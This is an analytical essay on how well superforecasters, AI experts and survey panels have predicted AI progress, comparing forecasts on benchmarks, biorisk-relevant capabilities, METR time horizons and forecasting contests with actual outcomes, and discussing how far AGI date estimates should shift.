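If forecasters expect to raise a probability next year, they should raise it now. Their forecast for a fixed date should therefore be about as likely to fall as to rise, and a long run of changes in the same direction suggests that they are giving new evidence too little weight. The researchers' implied chance of HLMI by 2042 rose from 29% to 40% and then to 50%. Two rises in a row would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that they updated too slowly. Metaculus's date for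 general AI moved back and forth in 2025, which looks more like noise or overreaction.

Moving every date earlier wouldn't necessarily have made the researchers more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates they gave for particular tasks with what happened. AI could write simple algorithms in Python in 2021, five years earlier than the researchers had predicted. But they had also predicted that it would beat the best *Angry Birds* players by 2020, and it still hadn't when the article came out. Nor were researchers always reluctant to change their minds. In the two later surveys, they gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 repeated tasks.

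In early 2025, nobody knew whether AI progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the earlier one. Todd put many of his forecasts halfway between the two, and they turned out too slow because the faster trend continued. The midpoint was reasonable at the time, but by the end of 2025 there was enough evidence to drop the slower trend, and he did. Keeping the same midpoint in 2026 would be harder to defend as caution.

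Quick responses can go wrong in the same circumstances. Greenblatt changed his forecast within weeks of GPT-5 and explained his reasons in detail, but the next eight months of evidence mostly went against his forecast. He had assumed a doubling time of 170 days, or about five and a half months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo was using four months and Lifland four and a half, because later models had kept up a faster pace.

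Both explanations can be true of the same forecasters. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecast of explosive economic growth after ChatGPT, and as Todd notes, AI has had no large effect on GDP so far, so their caution about the economy hasn't yet proved wrong. That doesn't justify how slowly they raised their forecasts of AI capabilities, which Todd found they had underestimated more than the experts had.

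## What resolved questions show about whether forecasters updated enough

We can't yet score forecasts of AGI in the 2040s. But many of the people who made them also answered shorter-range questions about AI, and we can now check whether they expected slower or faster progress than occurred.

Accuracy on short-range questions is evidence about a forecaster's AGI date only if the same beliefs produced both forecasts. Suppose someone gave AI a low chance of doing well at competition maths by 2025. If they expected AI to improve slowly in general, their AGI date is probably too late as well, but if they only thought no company would work on maths, the miss is weak evidence about their AGI date. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* warns that accuracy on nearer questions may not predict accuracy on longer-range ones.

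A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because when a good forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them should happen. A run of surprises in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance.

### Four AI results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers. They included the best AI scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and the year in which AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

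| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off on all four.

Over all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects, such as climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

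The experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Superforecasters may tend to expect new technology to arrive slowly. If so, their mistake about AI came from a rule of thumb that works well elsewhere, and they could correct it for AI without becoming more optimistic about everything.

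Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median beat the algorithm. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't prove that extrapolation is the best way to forecast AI.

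The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views about the risks facing humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. This test covered risk forecasts rather than AGI dates, and the accuracy scores combined questions about AI, nuclear weapons and hydrogen, so people who did well on the AI questions alone might still have had earlier AGI dates. But the tournament's most accurate forecasters didn't share a view of the long term that we could adopt.

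### A virology test passed years early

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would reach various abilities that might help someone cause an epidemic. One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures.

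The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected AI to match the best team of virologists on a virology test only after 2030. Across the abilities in the study, most experts gave dates between 2030 and 2040. The summary says that superforecasters also expected some of these abilities to take until 2030, but it gives no separate median for them. In April 2025, months after the survey, FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that o3 already matched the best team. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

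Misjudging the speed of future progress can't fully explain an error of at least five years that showed up within a few months. The participants probably also didn't realise how good AI already was at this kind of problem.

The median expert had also put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and the generalists answered similarly. In a later study, FRI asked 77 other superforecasters and experts about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. Some may not have heard about o3's result, and others may have doubted that it mattered. Still, if the first panel's reasoning was typical, the second panel's answer should have been closer to 1.5%. This is weak evidence that people update less when something happens than they say they would.

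### Did later forecasts do better?

Forecasters were already getting this kind of feedback before ChatGPT. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI benchmark scores a year ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was far above the range they considered plausible. FRI's tournament was just starting then, so its participants could have learned from the miss, but on average they still predicted too little progress.

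Steinhardt ran the contest again for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so at least one person who knew the field could forecast these scores well.

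By the end of 2024, that was true of a larger group. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. A few had strong forecasting records, but the group wasn't an elite team. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

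| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
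| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their uncertainty on the benchmarks was roughly right, since between 70% and 87% of their 80% ranges contained the result. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges did.

OpenAI presented o3 while the survey was open, which allows a rare comparison of forecasts made before and after a reasoning model was announced. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards about 10% above it. Different people answered before and after, but as a group they reacted strongly to o3, if anything slightly too much.

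LEAP's panellists did worse on a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But the test had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one.

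In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast how high METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

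The superforecasters' estimate implied a doubling about every seven months, since going from 1.5 hours to 3.5 takes about 1.2 doublings and 8.4 months were left in the year. Seven months was also METR's average doubling time for 2019 to 2025. Kokotajlo was using four months by then, which would have given 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

Their longer-term forecast implied even slower progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The Mythos result is less than 1.4 doublings short of eight hours, which would take under ten months even at one doubling every seven months.

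These measurements are rough, though. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for an earlier model's 50% time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. With errors that large, 3.1 hours and 3.5 hours are practically the same. The low forecasts for later years are better evidence that the panel expected a slowdown.

### Two newer outcomes

LEAP's superforecasters had expected AI to beat them at forecasting by 2028. In early 2026, Good Judgment still cited a large human lead on ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets. By July, the best system was slightly ahead of the superforecasters on those questions, and several systems were statistically level with them overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

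Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the company's complaint about the old human scores and adds that the superforecasters who produced them mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also suggests that some AI systems may do well by copying market prices.

Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, which had a current human baseline, gave a similar result. Ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference was far from significant. AI hasn't clearly beaten the best human forecasters, but 2028 no longer looks like an optimistic date for it to do so.

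The other outcome concerns the speed of AI progress. After more than two months with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who responded to GPT-5 by expecting slower progress, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

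METR's estimate is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. It also describes one company, which may have been catching up with its rivals.

### From missed benchmarks to earlier AGI dates

The argument for earlier dates is that forecasters, especially superforecasters, have repeatedly underestimated how much AI would improve over the next one to three years. Their AGI dates presumably rest on the same assumptions about the pace of progress, so those dates are too late unless the forecasters have already corrected the assumptions.

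One reply is that the resolved questions aren't independent evidence. Language models got better at maths, general knowledge and reading at the same time, for largely the same reasons, so a single misjudgment about language models would have made a forecaster wrong on all the questions.

How strongly the tournament's four AI results favour the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters' depends on whether the results were related. If they were unrelated, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. The evidence would then favour the experts' picture by a factor of 65. If a single cause produced all four, the chance of getting them all is the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the factor falls to 3.7.

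The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and the experts gave 45.5%. Someone who in 2022 put 90% weight on the superforecasters' view and 10% on the experts' would have forecast 23%. After the four results, that forecast should rise to about 28% if the results had one cause, or 42% if they were unrelated. The right forecast is probably much closer to 28%.

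I think this reply weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. If the cause that forecasters underestimated is also the one most likely to produce AGI, underestimating it is a serious error. Reasoning models are arguably a second surprise, since they improved through a new kind of training.

A deeper objection is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. People who agree about next year's scores can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate about benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

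The best evidence for this objection comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had the leading language models of summer 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts collected before the results came in.

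| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Months after o3 matched the best virologists on a written test, language models gave novices no measurable help with laboratory work. The superforecasters' forecasts were closest to this result, although the samples were small. They were more accurate here because of the same caution that had led them to underestimate progress on maths scores.

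Something similar may be true of office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's success on their own staff's tasks. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because specialists work faster than the people METR timed.

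Revenue is some evidence on the other side, because it was nearly double what AI Digest's respondents had forecast, even though they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Customers evidently found the models useful sooner than expected, but they can pay for a good AI assistant long before it can do a person's whole job.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that between 2019 and 2023, Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of AI publications. Naam argues that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated by a factor of more than 100 the length of real tasks that AI could do. These cases rule out moving every AI forecast earlier, but they don't change the record of forecasters underestimating benchmark scores.

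How far an AGI date should move depends on what the forecasters got wrong. LEAP's superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047, about 21 years after they answered. If they were right about the pace of progress but AI was five years further along than they thought, as with the virology test, the date becomes 2042. If they assumed that each doubling takes seven months when it takes four, and the whole 21 years shrinks in proportion, the date becomes 2038. If only half of that time depends on the pace of doubling, and the rest depends on things like reliability and messy real-world tasks, the date becomes about 2042.

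The gap between benchmarks and real work can be treated the same way. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant, it delays a milestone by less than two years at one doubling every four months. But Naam finds that the real-task figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that figure doubles only once a year, five doublings take five years, and the gap keeps growing.
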